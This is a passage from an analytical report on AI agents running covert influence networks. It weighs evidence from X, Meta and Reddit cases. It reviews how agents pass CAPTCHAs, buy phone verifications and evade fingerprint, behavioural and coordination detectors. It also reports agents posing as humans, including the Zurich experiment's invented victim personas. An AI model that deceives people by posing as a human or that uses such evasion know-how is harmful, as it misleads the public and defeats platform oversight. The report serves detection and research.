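That estimate of missed accounts could be too low. Researchers can calculate recall only for accounts whose true status they know or think they know. If an agent fooled the experts who labeled the test accounts, they would have labeled it genuine, and the model would have been counted as correct for agreeing with them. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the New York Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user." The 83% figure is less informative about agents that do this well.

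The study excludes other likely candidates, including burner accounts, which push a single narrative, and "deep cover" accounts, which post only about another country's politics and never mention China, Russia or Ukraine. An agent posing as an Ohio voter who complains about electricity bills would count as deep cover. The study also doesn't cover Iran or any platform other than X.

Even among the accounts the study counted, a stable total doesn't show that people were in control, because an operator could hand 3,000 old accounts to agents without changing it. IntelEye did much the same when it bought existing accounts. The slower posting and nightly breaks don't show who was in control either, because an agent, a careful employee or a simple scheduling program could produce them.

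Two Six Technologies offers two possible reasons why operators haven't used agents to open more accounts. They may lack the skills, or X may be well enough protected. Lack of skill will probably matter less as agents become easier to use, while X's protection depends on X keeping up with them. Operators may also have little need for new accounts. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in January Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" registered before X restricted sign-ups. He was explaining how pornographic spam could still flood X's search results during political unrest. An operator with millions of spare accounts would gain little from an agent that could open a few thousand more.

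Much of the work these accounts do also needs no language model. In 2026 only 10% of posts from the full group contained original content, and older software can re-share posts. But a small set of pro-Russia accounts, about 15 a year on average, had tens of thousands of followers each and posted mostly original content. It made up 72% of their posts in 2026, and much of it supplied the rest of the network. If agents were taking over these networks, the evidence would more likely appear in that small group than in the total number of accounts.

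Two Six, an American national security contractor, has a commercial interest in persuading customers that hostile accounts are getting harder to find and that its models can find them. That interest doesn't easily explain its finding about agents, since a surge of autonomous accounts would have made a better sales pitch. Outsiders can't check the result from the public summary, which names almost none of the accounts. Two Six provides the full report, with more detail on the method, only on request.

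### X's 200,000 accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about AI and energy. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X did not say who operated the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the rest of them were doing.

Nothing in the announcement shows that agents ran the accounts. Some posts included AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich while families opened their electricity bills, but a person could have requested and posted these. The most similar known case is Data Center Bandwagon, in which a Chinese team prompted ChatGPT for posts on the same subject. No public evidence establishes that the two were connected.

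A large number of accounts doesn't show that agents run a network either. In August 2019, years before such agents existed, Twitter disclosed a Chinese operation with 936 core accounts and a spam network of about 200,000 more. In 2020 it disclosed another, with 23,750 core accounts and around 150,000 that amplified them. Zhang, who reports these figures, writes for the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, but the figures come from Twitter.

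Clemson researcher Darren Linvill could check a small part of the announcement because his university keeps data from suspended X accounts. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). Most were links, several of them to local news about an auction held by PJM, an American grid operator. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

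The announcement had 3.2 million views by September 1, a far larger audience than the accounts appear to have reached, based on the evidence Linvill found. His search covered fewer than a third of the 200 political accounts and none of the others, so accounts he didn't check could have reached more people.

X announced the takedown in August, but the data center accounts that Linvill found had been active for only a few days in January. They therefore failed the tests of duration and survival, whether people, scripts or agents controlled them. Their quick removal is weak evidence of how X would cope with agents that behaved like people, because accounts that post links under one obscure hashtag are fairly easy to group together.

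Outside researchers once had much better evidence. DiResta recalls that platforms used to release data on the networks they removed, and that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. X, however, named none of the 200,000 accounts. With a full list, researchers could look for signs of adaptation, such as accounts that changed their subject or tone after readers ignored them, but they would still struggle to rule out that a person had directed the changes. DiResta notes that even a platform's private data on logins and devices did not always show who ran a network.

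### Whether the findings conflict

X's figure of 200,000 Chinese accounts is far higher than Two Six's range of 5,000 to 11,000 mostly because the companies counted different things. Two Six counted active accounts that lasted and at least sometimes shared explicitly pro-China content. The data center accounts posted two or three times about American energy policy and disappeared, so they would have met neither condition. X did not say whether most of its 200,000 accounts had ever posted.

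The Two Six study is relevant to only one part of the New York Times report, the Chinese campaign's activity on X. The Iranian and Israeli campaigns are outside its scope. The study could have missed the Chinese campaign's accounts if they avoided the subject of China. Even if it counted them, they may not have stood out, because the total varies by up to 6,000 accounts and a thousand run by agents could easily go unnoticed.

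American officials described some of the first cases, while Two Six found no wide adoption. Both findings are consistent with agent-run networks being new and rare. If agents could already open and run accounts cheaply and reliably, operators as persistent as Russia's and China's would have good reason to use them on a large scale. The lack of any visible increase on X up to 2026 is modest evidence that agents can't yet do this, or that they offer these operators little new.

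The X takedown and the Chinese campaign described by the New York Times are the easiest to confuse, because reports of both appeared within about three weeks and both involved suspected Chinese accounts on X. The known data center posts date from January, while the newspaper described campaigns from "recent months". No public evidence connects the takedown to the campaign. Combining the reports would suggest a Chinese network of 200,000 autonomous accounts, which neither X nor the New York Times reported.

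## Opening accounts, keeping them and avoiding detection

Only about one in ten of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its agents worked. An account can fail at sign-up, where the platform may set a puzzle and text a code to a phone number. It can also fail later, when the platform checks the device and connection, watches how the account behaves and compares it with other accounts. The early checks are weak, because agents can solve many of the puzzles and operators can buy phone verifications cheaply. The later checks look stronger, but most of the public evidence on them comes from test websites and archived posts, not from a platform trying to remove agents.

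### Puzzles at sign-up

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as dragging a jigsaw piece into place. In the spring of 2025, most CAPTCHAs still achieved this. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reports that people solved 93.3% of modern puzzles, drawn from 20 types, and that every agent tested solved far fewer.

A year later, the best agent came close to that figure on a different set of puzzles. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, first on a clean page and then surrounded by clutter and decoys. They also made harder versions of some types. In a final test, a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle, because many real services check visitors' behaviour as well as their answers. The table gives success rates for the three best agents and the weakest.

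| Agent | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder versions | Method checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The harder versions cover five of the ten types, and the check on method covers eight. On those eight, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% when only the answer counted and 24% when the method counted too. The researchers wrote their own rules for judging the method, so the drop shows a weakness that a CAPTCHA service could use but doesn't show what any commercial service catches today. Stronger models have come out since.

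Designers can make CAPTCHAs that are much harder for agents. On the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people succeeded 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds on average. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% and cost about $3,122 to run. Models that reasoned at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. Such puzzles protect a platform only if it adopts them, and perhaps only until the next models arrive.

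Results for a single attempt understate what an agent can do when a site lets it try again. In *COGNITION* (2025), models solved an average of 42.3% of puzzles on the first attempt. Where the first-attempt rate was above 40%, the chance of at least one success in three tries soon passed 80%, about what independent attempts would give (1 − 0.6³ = 78% at a 40% success rate). Six types of puzzle stayed hard for all the models, even with better instructions. Limiting retries is therefore part of the defense, at least for the easier puzzles.

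Scores on general web tasks are weak evidence of whether an agent can sign up for accounts, because researchers usually leave these checks out. WebVoyager, a standard benchmark, was designed to avoid websites that trigger CAPTCHAs, though *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that this is getting harder to guarantee. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed nine websites from another benchmark, and with them 20 of its 300 tasks, because at least half of the agent's attempts there ended at some kind of block. It didn't count CAPTCHAs at sign-up or login, and its agent never tried to solve a CAPTCHA. An agent could score very well on either benchmark without opening an account.

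### Phone numbers and what they cost

Many platforms try to confirm that a person is behind a new account by texting a code to a phone number before activating it. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards undermine this check by receiving the codes and selling them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these vendors' prices daily in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that introduced it.

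The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, puts the average price of verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply. Such rules can make fake accounts more expensive even when the platform doesn't require ID. Worldwide, the average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

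At the American price, 1,000 verifications would cost $260, but the real cost is higher because many fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer who paid for every failure at the first provider would spend nearly five times the listed price on each success. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM behind the number, since many platforms now block one type. Phone checks therefore still block some of the numbers for sale, but a well-funded operator would choose numbers that pass.

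Verification prices also rise before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a resident of another. They think influence operations are the likely cause of the rise. That is plausible, but scammers and legitimate campaigners may also want more accounts at election time, and the price data don't identify the buyers.

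The index covers only the code needed to open an account, so it doesn't show how many of these accounts survive their first month. A new account also has no friends or history, but operators can reuse old accounts that have a history, as Russian and Chinese operators have on X.

### Whether bought accounts still count as end to end

The list of eight stages includes buying as one way to obtain an account, so a network that uses purchased accounts can still count as run end to end by agents. Who buys them matters more. IntelEye's campaign fell short because people bought the accounts. If an agent with a budget had found a seller, paid, checked which accounts worked and bought more when the platform suspended some, it would have done the same job as a human operator who buys accounts.

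People still work at the SIM farm, but they don't run the network any more than employees of the company that hosts its software do. The SIM farm's staff don't choose the network's targets or messages, and may not know what the accounts are for.

A better objection is that buying accounts doesn't show that an agent can pass a platform's sign-up checks. A platform deciding whether to strengthen those checks needs to know whether agents can pass them, while someone estimating the harm a network could do may care only that it has accounts. Anyone reporting that agents "obtained" accounts should therefore say whether the agents registered or bought them, and whether a person arranged the purchase.

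The market also makes agents' failures with CAPTCHAs less reassuring. If an operator can pay a few dollars to avoid the sign-up page, the checks that still apply after sign-up matter most.

### Device and network signals

A platform can inspect the device and connection behind every visit to an account. The browser reveals details such as its version, screen size and fonts, and the connection reveals an internet address and some characteristics of the software that made it. Together these details form a fingerprint, which can expose automation even when the account has a convincing name and photograph.

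Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up nine test sites, each protected by one or more common defenses. They sent six web agents to fill in a short form, along with simpler bots and human visitors, making 1,449 visits in total. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through every defense, although Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

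That model's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved only 35% of the HLL puzzles on clean pages. An agent evidently doesn't have to be good at hard puzzles to get past defenses that many websites use. Some of these defenses normally judge the visitor's browser and behavior in the background instead of showing a puzzle.

However, the agents that got through were still distinguishable from people. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize which tool, or whether a person, had made each visit. Using all the signals together, it was right 99.3% of the time. Browser details alone gave 93.1% accuracy. The internet address and network alone gave 59.6%, partly because an agent on someone's own computer uses the same connection as its owner. "Stealth" modes, which are supposed to hide automation, often made an agent easier to spot by creating inconsistencies in its fingerprint.

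All the human visits came from the researchers' own two laptops, and the classifier was trained and tested on data from the same machines. The result is good evidence that today's agents leave traces, but platforms can't use it to estimate how many genuine users they would lock out by acting on those traces.

A trace of automation doesn't prove that a persona is fake. Fayolle and colleagues point out that some website owners want to admit agents, such as those that book train tickets for their users. If millions of people let agents handle their social media, a platform would have to choose between blocking every agent, which would block many real customers, and allowing them, which would remove a useful warning sign.

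### Behavior within a visit and over time

Agents also type, scroll and move the mouse differently from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each on a test website and had 56 students do the same tasks, which were booking flights, shopping and replying in a forum. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly than any of the agents.

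A classifier that used only this behavior had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.999 out of 1. With browser details alone it scored 0.82, mainly because agents running on the same computer often shared a fingerprint. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven agents, while Wang and colleagues' classifier caught all seven, which suggests that websites could detect many more agents than they do now.

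When the classifier had both behavior and browser details, it made no errors on the fifth of the data that the researchers set aside for testing. But that fifth contained only about 109 human sessions, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. On a platform with 100 million users, that would be three million people. The agents also weren't trying to type like students, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like humans.

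A platform can also track how much an account posts and when over a period of weeks. Investigators from the research group OpenMinds used this approach to catch bots that commented on Moldovan Telegram channels before the country's 2025 election. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting data, in which OpenMinds verified 584 bots among 30,297 commenting accounts. The bots averaged 148 comments each, compared with 17 for the other accounts. They also posted at regular times, repeated themselves and appeared together on several channels. Some of their comments were garbled attempts to use the rain to discredit the politician Maia Sandu.

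Tseng and colleagues then had an AI agent search the data for signs of manipulation, and it found more than 30 Russian bots that the earlier investigation had missed. Agents can therefore help defenders too. Because the original list was incomplete, a detector's success rate measured against it would have been slightly wrong.

These bots posted unusually often, and an agent that posted at an ordinary rate would be harder to find this way. The Malaysian network's warm-up period was probably meant to make its accounts look ordinary in this respect. Published detection rates may also be too high. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), standard benchmarks often overstate detectors' performance because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. A fairer test would compare bots with real people who post as often. The same paper notes that detectors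 often fail when bots' personas change.

### Comparing accounts with one another

An account that looks ordinary by itself may look strange beside others from the same network. Coordination detection relies on the assumption that legitimate users typically show what *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls "some level of uniqueness" in their actions. An investigator records each account's actions, such as the links it shared, and counts how many each pair of accounts has in common. If a pair shares more actions than chance would explain, the investigator connects the two accounts in a graph. Groups of accounts with many connections among them may be coordinated networks.

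For example, suppose six accounts each share ten links in a week, from a pool of 200 equally popular ones. Two accounts that chose at random would have 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 links in common on average, and the chance of four or more would be about 0.06%. The table shows how many links each pair has in common.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
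| **C** | | | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | | | | 0 | 1 |
| **E** | | | | | 1 |

If four links in common are enough for an edge, A, B, C and D are all joined to one another, and E and F have no edges. The four accounts have all six possible edges, so their cluster is as dense as it can be.

The cluster is much better evidence than any one edge. A platform with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs. If all the accounts chose links at random, about 29,000 pairs would have four or more in common. But the expected number of groups of four accounts with all six edges would be only about 0.00002 across the whole platform, treating the pairs as independent.

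Two people who each share hundreds of posts a week will have many in common by chance, especially if the posts are popular. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each pair of accounts with randomized pairs that are equally active and draw on equally popular material. It also gives rare items more weight than common ones. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

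Silva and colleagues repeat the calculation for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiply the results so that several weak signals can combine into a stronger one. In the example above, three links in common would have a probability of about 0.9%, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If the same two accounts overlapped just as improbably in their reposts, multiplying would give about 0.008%. This figure exaggerates how surprising the pair is, because many other combinations would have looked just as unlikely, so they use the product to rank accounts, not as a true probability.

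They tested eight versions of the method on nine state operations, using data that covered 152,000 accounts. They measured AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the fake ones. About half of the operations' 9,822 accounts were never ranked because they had too little activity to compare. Coordination detection was therefore unreliable even on older operations from public archives, whose operators did not have today's agents.

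Detecting coordination also can't show by itself that accounts are fake. Party volunteers who all share their leader's speech within an hour, for example, are real people who are coordinating. In one study of the 2019 British election, researchers treated accounts as coordinated if a similarity score in the top 1% linked them. A cutoff like this always flags some accounts, even when none are coordinating. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, use the same data and stress that it shows coordinated behavior but can't establish whether the accounts are authentic.

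### When every account writes differently

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested which signs of coordination remain when a language model varies the wording from account to account. They took real Telegram posts from 195 channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, and added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with posts written by a language model. The fake channels mostly published ordinary commentary and mixed the campaign's message into it. They posted nothing on Telegram. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were fake, which investigators of a real platform almost never know.

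The table gives the AUC of five detectors, first against campaigns that showed the signal clearly and then against campaigns that avoided or weakened it.

| What the detector compares | Signal clear | Signal avoided or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than chance |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 |
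| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

Detectors that look for copied text, shared links and simultaneous posting were useless against campaigns that avoided those signals. Comparing posts by meaning worked much better. It found every campaign that posted its message often, including those with channels split evenly between Russian and English. It performed poorly only on campaigns whose channels posted the message less often and made vague claims with no distinctive names.

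Even a detector with an AUC of 0.87 can be of little practical use. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning detector to catch 80% of the fake channels. It wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels when tested on the louder campaigns, but 16.6% when tested on the quiet campaign in which each channel wrote in its own voice. With ten fake channels among 195 real ones, that means flagging about 32 real channels to catch eight fakes. An analyst who checked only the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found no fakes.

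The error rate also varied between political groups. In the quiet campaign, the detector flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another. A platform that acted on these scores alone would punish some political communities much more than others.

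Even the 0.3% false-positive rate would cause problems on a large platform. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to a fake network, and the detector does as well as it did against the loud campaigns. It would catch 800 of the fake accounts but also flag about 3,000 real ones, so roughly four in five flagged accounts would be real. The platform would need other evidence before removing any flagged account.

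Shared infrastructure can supply some of that evidence, as it did against the Russian bot farm and LKM's fake news sites, because rewriting a post doesn't change where it came from. Public Telegram posts contain no logins or device data, so the *TeleTwin* results probably understate what a platform could detect with its private records. An operator also needs more money and effort to vary infrastructure than to vary wording, which is almost free.

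Shared targets are also hard to hide, since a campaign has to promote or attack something. In the USC simulation, for instance, the campaign agents overlapped much more in what they re-shared than ordinary users did. Accounts that avoid posting in the same minute may still take up a new subject on the same day because one operator chose it. But real people also take up a subject together after a big news story, so this timing signal needs support from other evidence.

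The quiet campaigns in *TeleTwin* escaped detection largely because they posted their message less often, but posting rarely also gives people fewer chances to see it. This trade-off may matter less to an operator whose personas can wait for months.

A further result suggests that detection on real platforms could get harder if more people have language models write their posts, even if operators don't improve. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated some of the tests on a simulated version of Telegram, in which a language model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. The meaning detector's AUC against the paraphrased campaign fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. This was partly because the fake channels published more ordinary material in this version, but more because the simulated channels scored about 40 times as high as real ones on the measure of coordination, so the whole platform looked like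 one campaign. Security teams that add detection to a simulator, as Olejnik suggests for IO Factory, could therefore get badly misleading results.

When some of the artificial channels could see the fake channels' posts, between 10 and 15 repeated the campaign's claims in their own posts, and the detector then flagged several of those channels as members of the campaign. Models are not reliable stand-ins for people, but the same difficulty would arise on a real platform, because the more a network gets real people to repeat its message, the more those people will look like part of it.

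## Joining groups and reaching real people

An agent that keeps its accounts still needs people to pay attention to them. It has to get the accounts accepted in a community, so that members reply to them and treat them as fellow members, and it has to spread its message beyond the network's own accounts. A persona can do one without the other. For example, it might become a regular in a group whose members never repeat what it says, or post a meme that thousands of people share without noticing who made it.

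### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, to post comments written by language models without telling anyone. Members of the community post their views to have them challenged, and they award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

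Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalized version, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would suit the community. Software assigned each post to a version at random, drafted several replies and had a model choose the best one.

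| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized version | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic version | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-style version | 9% | 5–14% |
| Reddit users | 3% | 2–3% |

The figure for Reddit users includes careless comments as well as good ones. Among individual users who commented regularly, the generic and personalized versions would still have ranked in the top 2%. Personal details about the author made little difference, and imitating the community's style seems to have made the comments less persuasive.

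These percentages come from a fairly small sample. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but more than half later disappeared, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the accounts earned roughly 70 deltas in total. A delta records only what someone said at the time, in a community that rewards people for changing their minds. The researchers did not follow up to see whether the change had lasted.

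A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, so the system was a pipeline with human approval. It is better evidence about whether users accept AI-written comments than about whether AI agents can operate on their own. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, although some may have suspected it and kept quiet. Acceptance was easier on r/changemyview because users there expect strangers to turn up and disagree. The draft omits the number of accounts and whether Reddit removed any of them during the experiment.

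Some accounts also lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 AI comments, including some from accounts posing as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers' draft paper doesn't compare comments that used an invented biography with those that didn't, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the personas helped.

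The researchers had not asked users or moderators for consent, and the community's rules banned AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they apologized for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made an important study impossible. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, arguing that the results were important and the risks minimal.

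Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) says the researchers decided not to publish. The results are therefore available only in a short draft without the underlying data.

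### Whether people recognize AI participants

Later studies asked people directly whether they had been talking to an AI. In the largest, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked together on a task in three-member text chats. Some of their teammates were AI agents, which the researchers disclosed only afterwards. Participants labeled 31.7% of the agents and 27.6% of the humans as AI, a gap so small that they may have been guessing.

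In groups of two people and one agent, a classifier that used features such as vocabulary and tone identified the agent 95% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Participants paid more attention to fast replies and scripted-sounding language, which were poor indicators. As with the detection methods tested on websites, a platform could in principle detect agents that its users miss. But the classifier was trained and tested on the same kinds of agents, so it might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

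People may often suspect that a discussion includes an AI but be unable to tell when it does. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students held discussions over four days, some with AI agents and some without. Afterwards, 61% to 66% of students in each condition thought an AI had taken part, including 61% of those in discussions that had none.

The same experiment suggests that an agent might become welcome in a group by answering people who would otherwise get no reply. Without AI, 63% of the students who posted received no reply, compared with 27% with generic agents and 21% with agents that had personas. Students with generic agents also felt more heard, at 5.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5. Many online groups have more people who want to talk than people who answer, and an agent can answer everyone. But students replied to only 24%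 of the persona agents' contributions, and the subject was holidays, on which a newcomer is unlikely to meet resistance.

People do better in some other settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people asked to find the humans in three-minute group chats were 72% accurate overall, but half of the participants they identified as human were agents. The study had only 17 human participants, 13 of them from computing, and used small open-weight models that wrote messages more than three times as long as people's.

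Seeing a real thread beside a fake one also helps people spot the fake, though not much. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit threads beside AI-generated ones. They picked the real thread 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the fake and 56% when the open-weight model Llama 3 70B had. People reading Reddit don't normally have a real version of the same thread for comparison.

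Practice at spotting AIs may matter more when a persona stays for months. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students played a game in which they voted on which player was an AI. Their odds of being right rose by about 21% with each round and were about 51% higher on the second day. Some tested other players by asking about their bodies or surroundings. Members of a real group can do this without trying, for example by asking who is coming to Saturday's meeting. Yan and colleagues measured only judgments made right after one conversation, so their result may overstate how long an agent could go unnoticed.

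### Closed groups

In most of these experiments, researchers placed the agent in the group. A closed group on Facebook, Telegram, WhatsApp or Discord is harder to enter because an administrator or existing member usually has to let the account in. There is very little public evidence that agents can do this, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of an agent being admitted to one of these groups and becoming an accepted member.

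The closest case on Facebook is the Israeli influence-for-hire network that used AI to mass-produce comments. Meta says a small cluster of the network's bots targeted New York City's mayoral campaign and posted in local Facebook Groups. An Iranian network targeting African countries also posted in local activist groups, using personas such as nurses and women's rights advocates. Meta doesn't say whether any of these groups were private, how the accounts got in or whether members answered them.

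People have done this work by hand. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes about 60 accounts that Clemson University researchers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The accounts posed as Latina women or residents of the British Isles, built followings with posts about subjects such as immigration and Scottish independence, and switched to pro-regime messages after the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026. According to Clemson's Darren Linvill, Iranian campaigns create such accounts manually and integrate them into particular communities before using the influence they gain.

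The AI-written impersonation of an Iranian activist held private conversations on Telegram, but with contacts the activist already had. Larger Telegram networks have mostly commented on channels, where subscribers can comment without joining a closed group. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) describes 3,634 automated accounts that did this in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine between January 2024 and April 2025.

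This lack of evidence is a weak reason to think that agents can't enter closed groups. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, researchers can't search private groups they haven't joined, and a successful agent would be hard to notice. But anyone who claims that agents can already infiltrate such groups is extrapolating from settings that were open to everyone.

### Meta's takedowns in 2026

A network can also build its own audience instead of joining existing groups. The Iran-linked meme network that Meta removed in August 2026 had only 31 Instagram accounts and four on Facebook, but it attracted about 79,400 Instagram followers. Personas posing as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities managed the meme accounts. This is probably the Iranian campaign that American officials described as run by AI agents, though Meta says only that AI generated some of the content.

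The operators also tried to reach larger audiences through prominent political figures and news outlets. Besides tagging people in posts, they sent these figures and outlets direct messages proposing collaborations, according to Axios. A Meta spokesperson said none of these approaches succeeded. If a politician had accepted, the network could have reached people who would never have followed an anonymous meme page, and it might have qualified for Category Five on the Breakout Scale. The Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines had more success when they offered editors finished articles.

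Meta rated the meme network's reach as "moderate". Several other networks in the same Meta report had comparable or larger followings, although Axios considers the meme network's numbers notable for a state-backed campaign.

| Network | Accounts removed | Followers of its Facebook Pages | Followers on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | – | 79,400 |
| Israel, for hire, aimed at several countries | 1,259 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
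| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 14 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 111 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Russia, aimed at Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | 64,600 | – |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 6 | 15,200 | – |
| Russia, the International Burke Institute | 15 | 200 | 200 |

Meta announced in March that it had removed an Iranian network whose personas included an American political scientist. The network had over nine times as many Instagram accounts as the meme network but only about half as many followers. Real users barely engaged with it, according to The Record's *Iran Instagram influence operation disrupted*. Memes may attract followers more easily than invented experts do, since people can enjoy a meme page without trusting it. Agents that could run thousands of personas would not necessarily reach more people than a few operators with a popular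 format.

### Why reach does not show changed opinions

Even a large following may have little to do with a network's politics. The operators in France and Spain attracted followers with patriotic advertisements and then introduced political posts. In the Hungarian case, the operators renamed dormant Pages just before the campaign, and some of those Pages had posted legitimate news. Their 15,200 followers may therefore include people who had chosen to follow something else. Some followers may also be fake, particularly in the Israeli network, which used automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular.

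Measures of reach can also conflict. The International Burke Institute spent around $6,400 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and had about 400 followers there, or $16 per follower. But OpenAI placed the operation in Category Three, above many networks with far larger followings. Dark Clark's Category Five rating means that prominent people and news outlets responded to its material. It doesn't measure whether their audiences believed it.

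View counts are no better as a measure of persuasion. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, examined 19 Bluesky accounts suspected of spreading Iranian narratives in March 2026. Posts that seemed designed to divide Americans averaged 150 reposts and reached an estimated 293,666 users. But about 42% of the posts in the data were other people's posts that the suspected accounts had reposted, so ordinary users may have written some of the popular ones. CSIS is also not certain that the accounts were Iranian.

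The study found the accounts "embedded" in 15 communities, which it identified from patterns of reposting, so someone who often reposts an account counts as part of its community even if the two have never talked. In a poll that CSIS cites, 61% of Americans already disapproved of the war, so many of those who shared the posts probably agreed with them beforehand.

DiResta's distinction between production and persuasion applies here. Testing persuasion requires comparing a network's followers with similar people who saw none of its posts. Suppose 60% of followers oppose a war before they see the posts and 64% oppose it a month later, while opposition in the comparison group rises from 60% to 63%. The posts caused at most one percentage point of the increase among followers, because the other three would have happened without them.

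A convincing study would randomly assign who sees the posts and record who actually saw them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, both of which limit the total effect. If a conversation moves people's opinions by five points, but only one resident in a hundred has that conversation, the town's average moves by only 0.05 points.

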